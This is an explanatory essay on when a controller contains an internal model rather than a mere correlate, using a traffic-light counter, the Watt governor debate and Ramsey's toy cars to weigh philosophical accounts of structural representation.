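# When a controller contains an internal model rather than a mere correlate

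## Controllers, correlates and models

In control theory and the fields that borrow from it, an internal model is a part of a controller that stands in for something outside the controller: the machine it drives, the body it moves, or the surroundings that disturb them. Many internal states vary with the outside world without being models of it. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the air temperature, but a thermometer would not usually be said to contain a model of the weather. It is hard to say what else a model requires. The question arises for steam-engine governors, bacteria, crickets, human arms and neural networks trained on board games, and experts on the same system have given opposite answers about whether it contains a model.

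### Control with and without feedback

A controller is the part of a system that acts on something else to bring about or keep a target condition. Engineers call the thing it acts on the plant. In *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002), the plant is the human body, including its muscles, its bones and the sensors that register their position.

A building site has a gate across its entrance, with a traffic light beside it. The gate should be open when the light is green and shut otherwise. The gate is the plant, and the electronics that run its motor are the controller. The light is part of the surroundings. It operates independently and determines the setpoint, which is the gate's desired state (open or shut) at each moment. Anything that pushes the gate away from the setpoint, such as wind, is a disturbance.

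A feedback controller measures the plant and acts on the difference between the measurement and the setpoint. The thermostat is the standard example. Lund University's lecture notes *Systems Engineering and Process Control* (2016) describe one in which a thermocouple turns the temperature of the water into an electrical signal, an amplifier compares it with a signal for the desired temperature, and the difference sets the heater's power. On the gate, a sensor at the hinge would take the measurement, and the motor would run until the sensor showed that the gate was fully open. If wind held the gate back, the motor would run for longer, even if the designer had not planned for wind. The drawback, according to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, is that the controller can respond to an error only after it appears.

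Feed-forward control does not measure the result. The controller computes its command from the setpoint and from facts about the plant gathered beforehand. Lund's example is an automatic door opener. The gate could likewise run on a timer. If the installer found that the motor takes four seconds to open it, the motor always runs for four seconds. On a windy day the gate stops short, and the controller does not correct the error. Pure feed-forward is useless for an unstable plant, one that runs away from its target when left alone, and it leaves some error even in a stable one. Most good controllers therefore combine feed-forward with feedback. Cruise control uses feedback to hold a car's speed as the load and road change, and can use satellite positioning to adjust the engine before road conditions change.

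This description already assumes a model. Lund University teaches that feed-forward control requires a model of the plant, while feedback control can work with a rough one. The installer's four-second setting records a fact about the gate, but nothing in the timer reproduces the gate's motion. The engineer certainly has a model, but that does not show whether the controller has one.

### Forward and inverse models

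Neuroscientists who study movement usually use "internal model" to mean a working part of the brain, and they distinguish two kinds. *Internal models in the cerebellum*, a 1998 review by Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, gives the definitions in common use. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and a command. An inverse model computes the command that should produce a desired result.

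A forward model predicts the effect of an action, while an inverse model works back from a wanted effect to the action that would cause it. For the gate, a forward model would turn "half open, motor on for two seconds" into "fully open", and an inverse model would turn "shut now, fully open wanted" into "motor on for four seconds".

An accurate inverse model can serve as a controller without modification. Given a goal, it produces a command that makes the plant reach that goal. In Grush's mathematical description, a good controller and its plant, connected in series, form an identity mapping from goal states to goal states. He adds that the controller typically computes *an* inverse rather than *the* inverse, because several commands may lead to the same result. For example, the motor could open the gate in four seconds at full power or in eight at half power.

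A forward model supplies a prediction, but something else has to choose the command. Wolpert and colleagues argue that fast, coordinated arm movements cannot rely on feedback alone, because biological feedback loops are too slow and make too small a correction for a given error. A forward model helps because it can estimate the arm's position before sensory feedback arrives.

These terms can be used so broadly that they cover almost everything. On Grush's description, any controller implements the inverse mapping, even one that works purely by feedback, reducing an error until none is left. By that standard, the thermostat implements an inverse of the water tank. Wolpert and colleagues use "inverse model" more narrowly, to mean a neural representation of the transformation from desired movement to command. The fact that a device as a whole turns goals into suitable commands does not show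 that any part of it represents how the plant behaves.

### A photocell and a counter

The gate's controller also needs the colour of the light. Suppose the light cycles through red, green and amber, showing each for one tick. Two devices could supply the colour.

One device is a photocell that faces the light and enters a different state for each colour. The other is a counter in a box, with no wire connecting it to the light. The counter cycles through the states 0, 1 and 2, advancing one state at every tick. The installer set it to 0 while the light was red, then sealed the box.

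For a week, both devices give the right colour at every tick. Each therefore has an internal state that is a correlate of the light, meaning that it varies with an outside condition, whatever else is true of it. Then a tarpaulin blows over the light, which keeps changing underneath. From then on the photocell registers only darkness, while the counter still steps from 0 to 1 as the light turns from red to green.

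What the counter has, and the photocell lacks, is a rule of its own that keeps pace with the light's rule. A structure-preserving map makes this exact. Write x for the colour of the light and next(x) for the colour that follows it. Write f for the mapping that pairs each colour with a state of the counter, so that red goes with 0, green with 1 and amber with 2. Write next' for the counter's own stepping rule. The map f preserves structure if, for every colour x,

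f(next(x)) = next'(f(x))

Letting the light step and then looking up the matching state of the counter gives the same result as looking up the matching state first and then letting the counter step. There are only three colours to check.

| Colour now, x | Next colour, next(x) | Its match, f(next(x)) | Counter now, f(x) | Counter next, next'(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
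| green | amber | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| amber | red | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so the counter passes.

The photocell has no next' to put into the equation, because its present state does not determine its next one. From "red" it goes to "green" if green light arrives and to "dark" if a tarpaulin covers it. Treating the incoming colour as an input to the rule would make the equation hold, but only trivially, because the photocell's next state is that input. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which builds a formal definition of a model on this condition, rules this out by requiring that whatever models a system that runs without input must also run without input.

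The map only has to be a homomorphism, which means that several states of the world may share one internal state. For example, a light whose lamps burn brightly on one round and dimly on the next has six states, but the same three-state counter still satisfies the condition because brightness doesn't affect which colour comes next. A one-to-one map of this kind is called an isomorphism, and the Principia Cybernetica Web notes that a model built on one offers no simplification.

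Not every simplification works, though. The gate's operation depends only on whether the light is green, but a device with just two states, "green" and "not green", could not always predict the next state, even if it might save money. "Not green" is followed by "not green" when the light is amber and by "green" when it is red. The controller therefore has to distinguish amber from red, even though the gate treats them the same.

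The condition is also weaker than it may seem. The equation also holds if red is paired with 1, green with 2 and amber with 0. Three of the six one-to-one pairings between the three colours and three numbers satisfy it. Suppose the installer set the counter to 0 one tick late, when the light was already green. The counter still has a structure-preserving map to the light, but a gate that opens whenever the counter stands at 1 will open on amber. The equation guarantees that the two cycles have the same shape, but not that they are in step or that anyone has wired the motor to the right number.

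The equation also does not establish that the counter is about the light, because it fits anything that repeats every three ticks. In *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, Chrisley asks what makes a state an anticipation of one thing, such as a light, rather than another, such as a clock. Designers of engineered systems often decide this in advance. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) describes how theorists and designers frequently assume that the environment has a certain structure and that sensor data reflect it in a pre-defined way, which helps them give meaning to the symbols inside the robot. But Chrisley does not think that observers can interpret a system however they like. He points out that a stone does not become an anticipatory system because somebody decides to see it as one.

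### Five questions

Five questions bring out these differences in any device, animal or network.

1. Correspondence: does the internal state change as its target changes? The photocell's state does so until the tarpaulin falls, and the counter's does so throughout.
2. Use: does behaviour depend on that match? It does if the counter drives the gate's motor, and it does not if the counter sits on a shelf, however well it keeps step.
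3. Decoupling: can the state run without current input from the target? The counter can, and the photocell cannot.
4. Error: can it be wrong in a way the system can register? If the site manager gives green a second tick, the counter falls out of step and nothing inside its box shows it, but a controller with both devices could compare them.
5. Source of the match: is the match in the state, or supplied by whoever reads it? The three-step cycle is in the counter, while the decision to pair 0 with red was the installer's.

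### Why the answer matters

Claims that a system foresees results, rather than reacts to them, usually rest on its having a model. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system, in the wording Chrisley quotes, as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and changes its present state according to what the model predicts for later. Rosen insisted that the system responds to the prediction, not to the data used to make it.

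Behaviour that looks like foresight is not enough to show that a controller contains a model. Suppose the gate takes a whole tick to open. A controller that starts the motor when the light turns green will have the gate open just as the light turns amber. A controller with the counter can step the rule ahead, find that 1 follows 0, and start the motor during red. But a controller with only a photocell and the instruction "start the motor on red" opens the gate at exactly the same moment. Its designer noticed the order of the colours and wired the consequence in, and the controller responds to the red in front of it. Somebody watching the gate could not tell the two controllers apart until the tarpaulin came down. Chrisley guards against a related mistake by restricting his discussion to systems in which the equations for anticipation capture real causal dependencies rather than merely describe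 the behaviour.

The two controllers also fail differently. With the tarpaulin in place, the photocell's gate stays shut, which is inconvenient. If the manager retimes the light, the counter's gate will eventually open on red.

People disagree about particular cases partly because they use the word "model" differently. Control engineers often mean a description that helps them design a controller. Lund University, for example, teaches students to get a rough one by changing the plant's input abruptly and recording how long the output takes to respond and where it settles. The controller doesn't have to contain any of that record. Control theorists who study internal models can mean a structure-preserving map, and Baltieri and colleagues stress that this map belongs to a designer's descriptions of the systems it relates, not to the systems themselves. Neuroscientists generally mean a circuit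 that predicts the results of commands or finds the commands that would produce a given result. Philosophers tend to mean a structural representation, an internal item that stands for its target by sharing its pattern of relations, as a street map does. In machine learning, a world model is an internal state or component that captures how an environment's states are arranged or change, and a network usually has to learn it.

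Baltieri and colleagues consider it unclear whether all these researchers mean the same kind of mathematical object, and they claim only to have taken some steps towards an answer. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a device and still disagree about whether it contains a model. The counter, for example, satisfies the structure-preserving condition perfectly, but it is not a forward model of anything the controller does, because it takes no command and nothing that happens to the gate affects the light.

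## The Watt governor: a correlate that does control work

A steam engine in a textile mill drives many looms at once. Its speed depends on its steam supply and its load, so connecting another loom slows the others. James Watt's remedy was the centrifugal governor, which lets in more steam when the engine slows and less when it speeds up. According to UW–Madison Physics' *Centrifugal Governor*, millers had already been using the mechanism since the seventeenth century to regulate the distance and pressure between millstones.

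The governor is a feedback controller, and the engine is its plant. For thirty years philosophers have argued about whether the angle of the governor's two swinging arms represents the engine's speed.

### How the governor works

A belt from the engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle, so the spindle's speed is proportional to the engine's. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing out and the higher the arms rise. A linkage joins the arms to the throttle valve in the steam pipe, closing the valve as the arms rise and opening it as they fall.

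Suppose a weaver disconnects a loom. With less load, the engine speeds up, which turns the spindle faster and raises the arms. This partly closes the valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down again.

The arms obey the equation for a pendulum hanging from a rotating hinge:

θ'' = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − rθ'

Here θ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, θ' is the rate at which that angle changes, and θ'' is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is a gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. Gravity is g, the length of the arm is l, and friction at the hinge is r. The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is the drag of the hinge.

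When the arms have settled, θ' and θ'' are both zero, so the first two terms must cancel. Dividing both by sinθ leaves (nω)² cosθ = g/l, and therefore

nω = √(g / (l cosθ))

For an arm 0.3 metres long at 30 degrees, l cosθ is about 0.26 metres, so the speed is √(9.81/0.26), or about 6.1 radians per second, a little under one turn per second. The same arm settles at 39 degrees at 6.5 radians per second and at 48 degrees at 7. Below about 5.7 radians per second it hangs straight down whatever the speed, so the angle tracks the speed only within a working range.

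Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the governor cannot keep the engine's speed constant, contrary to what textbooks often say, because the angle of its arms is both the sensor and the actuator. The arms let in more steam only by hanging lower, and they hang lower only if the engine turns more slowly. A heavier load therefore leaves the engine running slightly slower, the steady-state error typical of proportional control.

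### Van Gelder's case against representation

The philosopher Timothy van Gelder made the governor famous outside engineering with *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995). He proposed it as an alternative to the digital computer for picturing the mind. For contrast, he described an imaginary governor that works like a computer program. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the pressure change and valve adjustment needed, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's governor does the same job without these separate steps. Van Gelder thought a brain might likewise work without representations.

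He accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it. He gave four reasons against saying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, though he admitted that the idea is tempting. The first was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, which suggests that the notion explains nothing here. The second was that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough, since many things correlate without one representing the other.

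His third argument was that the arm angle and the engine speed do not even correlate properly. The heavy balls take time to move, so when the weaver disconnects a loom, the flywheel speeds up first and the arms follow. Meanwhile, the valve responds to an angle that lags behind the speed. The angle and the speed match reliably only at equilibrium, when the valve needs the least adjustment.

Van Gelder considered his fourth argument the deepest. At every moment, the engine's speed determines how the arms move and the arms' position determines how the engine's speed changes, so the governor never takes a reading first and then acts on it. He concluded that "standing for" is too simple a relation to describe two things that continuously shape each other, and that their relationship should be described with a pair of coupled differential equations.

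### Bechtel's reply

William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argues that the governor's arm angle represents the flywheel's speed. On his account, a representation must carry information about something and have a user that relies on it because it carries that information. The arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve mechanism uses it to set the flow of steam. Watt had to add the arms because the valve mechanism can use an arm's position but can't use the flywheel's speed directly. Bechtel says that anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start with how the arms register the speed, whether or not they used the word "representation".

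This addresses the first two arguments. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough, and the valve supplies what is missing. He answers the third by treating the lag as misrepresentation, relying on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's view that a state can represent something without ever matching it, as long as representing it is the state's function. On this view, a radiation alarm that has only ever given false alarms still represents radiation leaks.

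Weinberger's analysis suggests that the lag matters less than either side assumed. He treats the arms as settling instantly at the angle that fits the current speed, and this hardly changes his explanation of how the governor regulates the engine. The lag is not what makes the governor work, but it can matter in practice, since later and more powerful engines could keep swinging above and below their target speed.

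Bechtel answers the fourth argument by saying that one thing can stand in for another while the two are coupled, and can help to change the thing it represents. This seems right. When a driver sees the speedometer needle climb and eases off the accelerator, the needle comes back down, and it shows the car's speed throughout.

It is less clear that the angle represents speed. When the engine runs steadily, the push of the steam balances the drag of the looms. The angle sets the steam, so each settled angle goes with exactly one load as well as one speed. Weinberger argues that the governor's job is better described as matching steam to load than as fixing speed, and on that description one could say that the angle represents the load. Bechtel could reply that the load affects the arms only by changing the speed. But then the arms' physical connections determine what the angle represents, rather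 than the usefulness of the result.

### Nielsen's repair

In 2010 another philosopher, Nielsen, offered a different answer to the problem of the lag. Bechtel (2011), in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*, calls it much better than his own earlier answer. Nielsen argues that the angle seems a poor guide to speed only because everyone has considered it alone. The arm equation relates the speed to the arms' angle, velocity and acceleration together.

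To get the speed, move gravity and friction to the left-hand side:

θ'' + (g/l) sinθ + rθ' = (nω)² cosθ sinθ

Then divide by cosθ sinθ, take the positive square root, and divide by n:

ω = (1/n) √[(θ'' + (g/l) sinθ + rθ') / (cosθ sinθ)]

When the arms are off the vertical, their motion at any instant exactly determines the engine's speed at that instant.

For example, when the same 0.3-metre arms are at 30 degrees, with a friction constant of 2 per second and no acceleration, the spindle turns at about 6.1 radians per second if the arms are still. It turns at about 6.3 if they are rising at 0.5 radians per second, and about 6.0 if they are falling at that rate. The same angle therefore occurs at three different spindle speeds, which the arms' velocity distinguishes.

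The repair restores an exact match, but it makes the claim about use harder to defend. The linkage is rigid, so the valve's opening depends only on the angle of the arms. At 30 degrees the opening is the same whether the arms are rising or falling. Bechtel, following Nielsen, replies that the valve does respond differently, since it is closing in one case and opening in the other. That is true, but only because the valve moves whenever the arms move. Nothing in the governor combines the angle, velocity and acceleration as the formula does. The valve uses the angle, which matches the speed imperfectly, while the exact match belongs to a combination of quantities that only a person with the formula works out. Bechtel's best reply would be that the representation is the arms' whole motion over time, not their state at an instant, and he does suggest that representations may often be processes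 of this kind.

### Chemero's challenge

Even if the arm angle represents the speed, explaining the governor may not require saying so. Anthony Chemero, in *Anti-representationalism and the dynamical stance* (2000), separates the claim that a system contains no representations from the claim that nobody needs the notion to explain it. He gives reasons for thinking the first claim false, but the second is harder to dismiss. Two differential equations, one for the arms and one for the engine, describe everything the governor does, and it is unclear what calling the angle a representation would add for an engineer who already has them.

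Nielsen answers that the equations already describe the representation. Solving the arm equation for ω shows which features of the arms carry the information about speed, and exactly how. The dynamical account therefore gives the details of the representational one and doesn't compete with it. Bechtel accepts this but notes that the formula gives the speed at only one moment, and that following the speed through time also requires the second equation, which describes the governor's effect on the engine.

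This answer shows only that the two accounts are compatible, and Chemero asked for more. An engineer who never used the word "represent" could do the same algebra and make the same predictions. Solving for a variable also proves little by itself. Any pendulum on a rotating hinge obeys the arm equation, so we can calculate its spindle's speed from its motion in the same way, even if it controls nothing.

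Bechtel has a better answer. The equations describe how the arms move, but they do not explain why Watt put them there. He did so because the valve needed access to the engine's speed, and the arms provided it in a form the valve could use. Bechtel argues that this is more than a helpful way for people to think about the machine, because the two connections, from the flywheel to the arms and from the arms to the valve, are physical parts of the governor. Without them it would not be a controller. This account explains more than the equations do, though "measures" would serve nearly as well as "represents". Readers who accept William Ramsey's general argument that detectors are not representations will prefer "measures".

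### Representing the speed and modelling the engine

One can accept that the arm angle represents the engine's speed but deny that the arms model the engine, because a model would also have to reproduce how that speed changes. Both sides of the debate often overlook this distinction and ask only whether the governor contains a representation.

The engine's speed follows a different equation from the arms' angle. In Weinberger's notation it is

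Iω' = P1 − P

where ω' is the rate at which the speed changes, I is rotational inertia, P1 is the turning force from the steam, and P is the opposing force from the load. Nielsen's formula contains gravity, the length of the arms, their friction and the gearing, all of which are facts about the governor. It contains neither I nor P. It can tell an engineer how fast the engine is turning now, but not how fast it will be turning a second from now.

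Now take the belt off and stop the spindle. The first term of the arm equation vanishes, leaving

θ'' = −(g/l) sinθ − rθ'

which describes an ordinary pendulum with friction. From 30 degrees the arms reach the bottom in about a third of a second, if the friction is light, and they soon come to rest there. As they fall they open the valve, so the engine gets more steam and speeds up. The angle is now moving in the opposite direction from the one that would match the speed.

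The counter by the gate kept step with the light behind the tarpaulin because its own rule matched the light's. The governor's arms also have their own rule, but it does not match the engine's. The engine can run steadily at any speed, provided the load balances the steam. A structure-preserving map would have to pair each steady speed with an angle at which the disconnected arms stay put. The only such angle is straight down, so the map would pair every speed with the same angle, and the angle would carry no information about speed.

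In practice the spindle would coast after the belt came off, and the arms would sink gradually. This slightly resembles an engine coasting after somebody shuts off its steam. But this engine still has steam, and its speed depends on the balance between the steam and the load from the looms, which nothing in the governor reproduces. Putting the belt back restores the match between arm angle and engine speed, but only in the way that uncovering the light restores the match between the photocell's output and the light.

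The MONIAC is a hydraulic computer in which water flowing between tanks imitates the flow of money through an economy. It would pass this test because its water keeps flowing without any connection to a real economy. *Embodied cognition as analog computation* (2018) recommends the MONIAC as a better comparison for cognition than the governor, and criticizes philosophers for relying too much on intuitions about simple systems.

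Part of the dispute is therefore about what "representation" means. Bechtel's lecture slides *Representation* explain that Grush calls a state that merely carries information about its target a "presentation", and keeps "representation" for a model that a system can use off-line. Van Gelder is right about the governor on Grush's usage but wrong on Bechtel's, though the arms are not a model of the engine on either usage.

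### The five questions

1. Correspondence: yes, within the working range and with a lag. The angle alone matches the speed exactly only when the arms have settled.
2. Use: yes. The angle sets the valve, and the governor could not regulate the engine otherwise.
3. Decoupling: no. Without the belt, the arms fall and stay down, whatever the engine does.
4. Error: the angle can be wrong, but the governor cannot register it. If the belt slips, the arms hang too low and the valve opens too far, and the governor has no second reading of the speed to compare with the first.
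5. Source of the match: the link between speed and angle is in the machine, since the belt and the balls produce it. The exact match needs somebody to apply Nielsen's formula.

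## A toy car guided by an internal track: the structural account of models

The governor's arms set the steam valve, but nothing in the governor reproduces how the engine behaves. A vehicle can similarly get round a bend by reacting to it on reaching it, or it can carry something shaped like the bend and follow that instead. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, compares these methods using two toy cars, an example he develops from one by the philosopher Robert Cummins. Many philosophers of cognitive science now think that having an internal model means working something like the car that carries the shape of the bend. Their critics think the two cars differ less than they seem to.

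### Two ways round an S-bend

The course has a wall on each side and bends first left, then right. Ramsey begins with drivers in the cars, then replaces them with simple steering machinery.

One car has rods sticking out towards the walls. When a wall pushes a rod inwards, the rod turns the steering wheel so that the car veers away from the wall. The other car has an S-shaped groove instead of rods. A small rudder moves along the groove, and the front wheels point whichever way the rudder points.

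Suppose the groove car's engine also moves the rudder along the groove, by one centimetre for every metre the car travels. The course bends to the left after 10 metres and to the right after 25 metres. The groove must therefore bend to the left after 10 centimetres and to the right after 25 centimetres, and somebody must put the rudder at the start of the groove when the car is at the start of the course.

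The rod car can get round a course it wasn't built for, but it has to touch a wall before it turns. The groove car turns on time without touching anything, but it will crash on almost every course except its own.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey thinks cognitive scientists use the word "representation" too freely. In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he complains that if every internal state that responds reliably to an input represents that input, a theory of the mind without representations becomes almost inconceivable. He imagines somebody who announces a representational theory of disease but uses "representations" to mean ordinary viruses and bacteria, which would explain a good deal about disease without representing anything.

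The job description challenge is to explain how a physical state does its job by standing for something. Biologists can describe the job of a gene and then look for the molecules that do it. The job of a representation is harder to describe, because the usual words for it are "informing" and "standing for", and a person has to read a map or a road sign for it to do either, while nobody reads the groove in the toy car.

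Ramsey argues that detectors, which he calls receptors, fail the challenge because they are only causal relays. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, repeats two of his examples. A gun's firing pin passes on the pull of the trigger, and gunsmiths include it for that reason, but it does not represent the trigger. Ramsey also imagines planting a tree for its shade. The length of its shadow depends on the sun's position, and he plants the tree because of that dependence, yet he uses the shadow only as shade. The rods on the car are like the firing pin, because their role is fully explained by the wall pushing the rod and the rod turning the wheel.

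The groove has a better claim to be a representation. Ramsey accepts an internal item as a representation if it has the same structure as some outside system and the device uses it as a surrogate for that system when solving a problem. He calls this an S-representation (S for "simulation" or "structure"), though most philosophers now say "structural representation". He thinks that theories of the mind as a symbol-processing computer contain such items, whereas the later neural-network theories mostly contain receptors and so have moved back towards behaviourism. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, disputes this history, since many neural-network researchers assume that a trained network takes on the structure of its task.

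One might object that the groove is a relay too, because the rudder rubs against it just as a rod rubs against a wall. More broadly, Tonneau asks who uses the representations inside a brain, given that pictures and maps count as representations only because people use them that way. He thinks Ramsey's own analysis casts doubt on every sort of internal representation.

But the rubbing parts explain only why the groove car turned left after 10 metres. They don't explain why that was the right place to turn, because the walls don't affect the groove. That explanation must mention that the groove bends where the course bends. The rod car's turn can be explained without such a match, because the wall itself caused it.

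### Four conditions

Paweł Gładziejewski took up Ramsey's challenge in *Explaining cognitive phenomena with internal representations* (2015). He arrived at four conditions, which Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), considers the most demanding account available. An internal item is a structural representation of a target if:

1. the item and the target are structurally similar;
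2. the system uses this similarity to guide its actions towards the target;
3. the item is decouplable from the target;
4. the system can detect the item's errors.

These come close to the first four of the five questions about the governor. Gładziejewski took them from ordinary maps. A street map has the same layout as the city, people use that layout to find their way, they can consult it at home before a trip, and they conclude it is wrong if it keeps getting them lost. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, identifies this analogy as a key motive for the approach. Maps are clearly representations, so a mechanism in the brain that works the same way should count as one too.

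**Similarity.** Write R for a relation between two places on the course, such as "is 15 metres before", and R' for the matching relation in the groove, "is 15 centimetres before". A one-to-one mapping f from places on the course to places in the groove preserves the structure if, for any places a and b,

R(a, b) exactly when R'(f(a), f(b))

The two bends are 15 metres apart on the course and 15 centimetres apart in the groove, so they meet the condition. Only some features have to match, so the groove doesn't need to reflect the colour of the walls. The equation for the counter and the traffic light was a condition of the same kind, with "is followed by" as the relation. The rod car also has some similarity to its surroundings, because the rod is further in when the wall is closer.

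The groove car uses the layout of its groove to steer. Gładziejewski and his critics disagree mainly about whether the rod car makes any use of its own small similarity.

Gładziejewski calls an item weakly decoupled if no causal chain runs from the target to both the item and the part of the system that uses it. It is strongly decoupled if the whole system has no causal contact with the target. On the course, the groove car's tyres touch the ground, so the groove is only weakly decoupled. If someone lifts the car onto a stand and starts the engine, the front wheels still swing left and then right at the proper intervals, with no course nearby. On the same stand, the rod car's wheels stay pointed straight ahead. Many philosophers, including Andy Clark and Rick Grush, treat the ability to run without the target as the mark of a genuine representation.

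Neither car meets the condition that error be detectable. If the groove is wrong, the groove car scrapes along the wall and carries on. By Gładziejewski's full list, then, the groove is not a structural representation, although it satisfies Ramsey's account. Fitting rods to the groove car would fix this, because a push on a rod would show that something had gone wrong. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, recommend a similar combination, in which the internal model predicts what the detectors will register and the mismatch measures the model's error. They point out that without detectors, an internal simulation could go badly wrong and nothing would correct it.

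This shows that detecting errors is useful, but not that something must detect errors to be a model. Facchin, who keeps the condition for the sake of argument, finds no justification for it in Gładziejewski's work except that it excludes awkward counterexamples. He adds that a failure does not reveal its own cause, since people can also get lost by misusing an accurate map. A push on a rod might mean that somebody cut the groove badly, or that the groove is perfect and the rudder started a centimetre late. Ramsey reasonably insists that a representation must be capable of being wrong, but the groove can be wrong whether or not the car can detect the error.

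### Varying the similarity

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also make the second condition precise. They use James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, intervening to change X alone would change Y. Here X is how similar the internal item is to its target, and Y is how well the system does its task. If the system exploits the similarity, raising X should raise Y and lowering X should lower Y.

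The groove car easily passes this test. If the groove's left turn is at 10.5 centimetres instead of 10, the car turns half a metre late and may brush the wall. At 13 centimetres, the car runs into the wall.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that an item's structure determines what the system does, but not whether it succeeds. This answers the objection that the groove's shape explains the car's success and its similarity to the course adds nothing, since nobody can change the similarity without recutting the groove or rebuilding the course. Suppose a mechanic fits a mirror-image groove, which veers right first. The car crashes. If the mechanic then mirrors the course as well, the car gets round again. Because the same groove fails on one course and succeeds on the other, its shape alone doesn't predict success, but the degree of match between groove and course does.

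Their biological example is the rat. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation, contains place cells, which fire when the rat is in particular places. They adopt the hypothesis that the tendency of these cells to fire together has the same structure as the distances between places in the rat's surroundings. They imagine distorting this pattern by a chosen amount in a rat that has already learned to find food in a maze. If the rat exploits the similarity, it should become worse at finding the food in proportion to the distortion.

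This is a thought experiment, not a result. The evidence they cite is less direct. Rats can store separate maps for separate mazes, and place cells sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes, both during sleep and when the rat is planning. They only presume that the rat uses these sequences to choose its route.

They add that, beyond some point, more similarity can make performance worse. A map that reproduced every detail would be too cumbersome to use, and a statistical model that fits its data too closely predicts new data badly.

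They argue that the same test gives a different result for a detector. A thermostat may contain a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature. Its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17, so the shapes have the same order as the temperatures. If somebody altered the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17, the thermostat would work as before, provided that each temperature still produced its own shape and each shape still put the furnace in the right state. But if somebody sawed the car's groove into a straight piece, a left turn, another straight piece and a right turn, then glued them back in the wrong order, the car would crash, even though each piece would still turn the wheels as it did before.

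Facchin objects that the interventionist test counts too many things as representations. The less a firing pin's position matches the trigger's, the more randomly the gun fires, so the match affects the gun's success even though the pin represents nothing. He is right that the test is not sufficient, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that what happens to a representation depend partly on its internal set-up, not just on its target. They compare somebody who knows a route by heart, and turns left on seeing the church, with somebody who follows satellite navigation in a strange city. The church controls the first person's turn, while the stored map strongly influences the second person's. A firing pin has nothing like the stored map, so it does not meet this requirement.

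### Newman's problem

Structural similarity is very easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure.

We can pair any four objects, such as a shoe, a spoon, a brick and a lamp, with the four stretches of the course in any way we like. If we then say that one object "precedes" another whenever its stretch comes before the other's, the objects have exactly the structure of the course. We can do this with any collection that has enough members, so to say only that *some* relation among a device's states matches the world is to say little more than that the device has enough states.

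The usual answer is to restrict which relations count. Nicholas Shea, in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires a correspondence to be exploitable. The system's behaviour must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and that relation must match one in the world that matters to what the system does. Unlike the shoe "preceding" the lamp, the order of the turns in the groove affects what the car does.

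Facchin reports Shea's example of a correspondence that fails because the animal, a vervet monkey, does not exploit it. Suppose vervets have three alarm calls for three predators, and the higher the call, the taller the predator. The pitches then have the same structure as the heights. But a vervet responds to each call separately and makes no use of their relative pitch.

This seems to deal with Newman's problem for the groove, because anyone can see which relations the rudder responds to. It helps less with a trained neural network, where nobody knows beforehand which relations among the internal states affect the output.

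### Do detectors have structure too?

Morgan accepts that structural representations exist but denies that they differ from receptors. He argues that anything that satisfies one notion, properly stated, also satisfies the other. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) likewise hold that detectors correspond structurally to their targets, in which case the two cars would differ only in degree. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski offered the altered thermostat in reply to Morgan.

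Facchin has an ingenious answer to it. He grants that the order of the strip's shapes by size does not matter, but argues that their order in time does. If a room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip must take its cold, mild and hot shapes in that order. If it takes its hot shape while the room is still mild, the furnace does the wrong thing. Every working detector therefore depends on at least one structural similarity, that of sequence. Vervets likewise need their calls to come in the same order as the predators in order to survive.

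The sequences have to match, but in the thermostat this requires nothing beyond a match at each moment. If the strip has the right shape at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, its shapes are in the right order without any part of the thermostat having to arrange them. Nor could anybody intervene on the sequence in Woodward's sense, because disturbing it means giving the strip a wrong shape at some moment.

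The groove car's wheels turn left at 10 metres because of where the left turn lies in the groove. The order inside the car therefore produces the match at each moment, which is the reverse of what happens in the rod car. Facchin rejects a related proposal, that similarities in time should not count at all, as ad hoc and as excluding too many neural networks. That objection does not apply here, because the sealed counter's similarity to the traffic light was a similarity in time, and the counter produced it without help from the light.

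Facchin also denies that decoupling separates models from detectors. He describes the DidaBots, simple robots that gather cubes into clusters. Their proximity sensors are at the sides, so they cannot detect anything straight ahead. When a side sensor registers a cube, the robot turns away from it. A robot that meets a cube head-on pushes it as long as its sensors register nothing, and leaves it behind when it turns away from another cube. The pushing therefore depends on sensors that are out of contact with any cube.

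The rod car does the same on a straight stretch, where it keeps going because neither rod touches a wall. This technically satisfies weak decoupling. But an idle rod is in the same state whether the next bend is one metre away or twenty, while the groove car's rudder moves closer to the next turn in its groove as the car approaches the bend.

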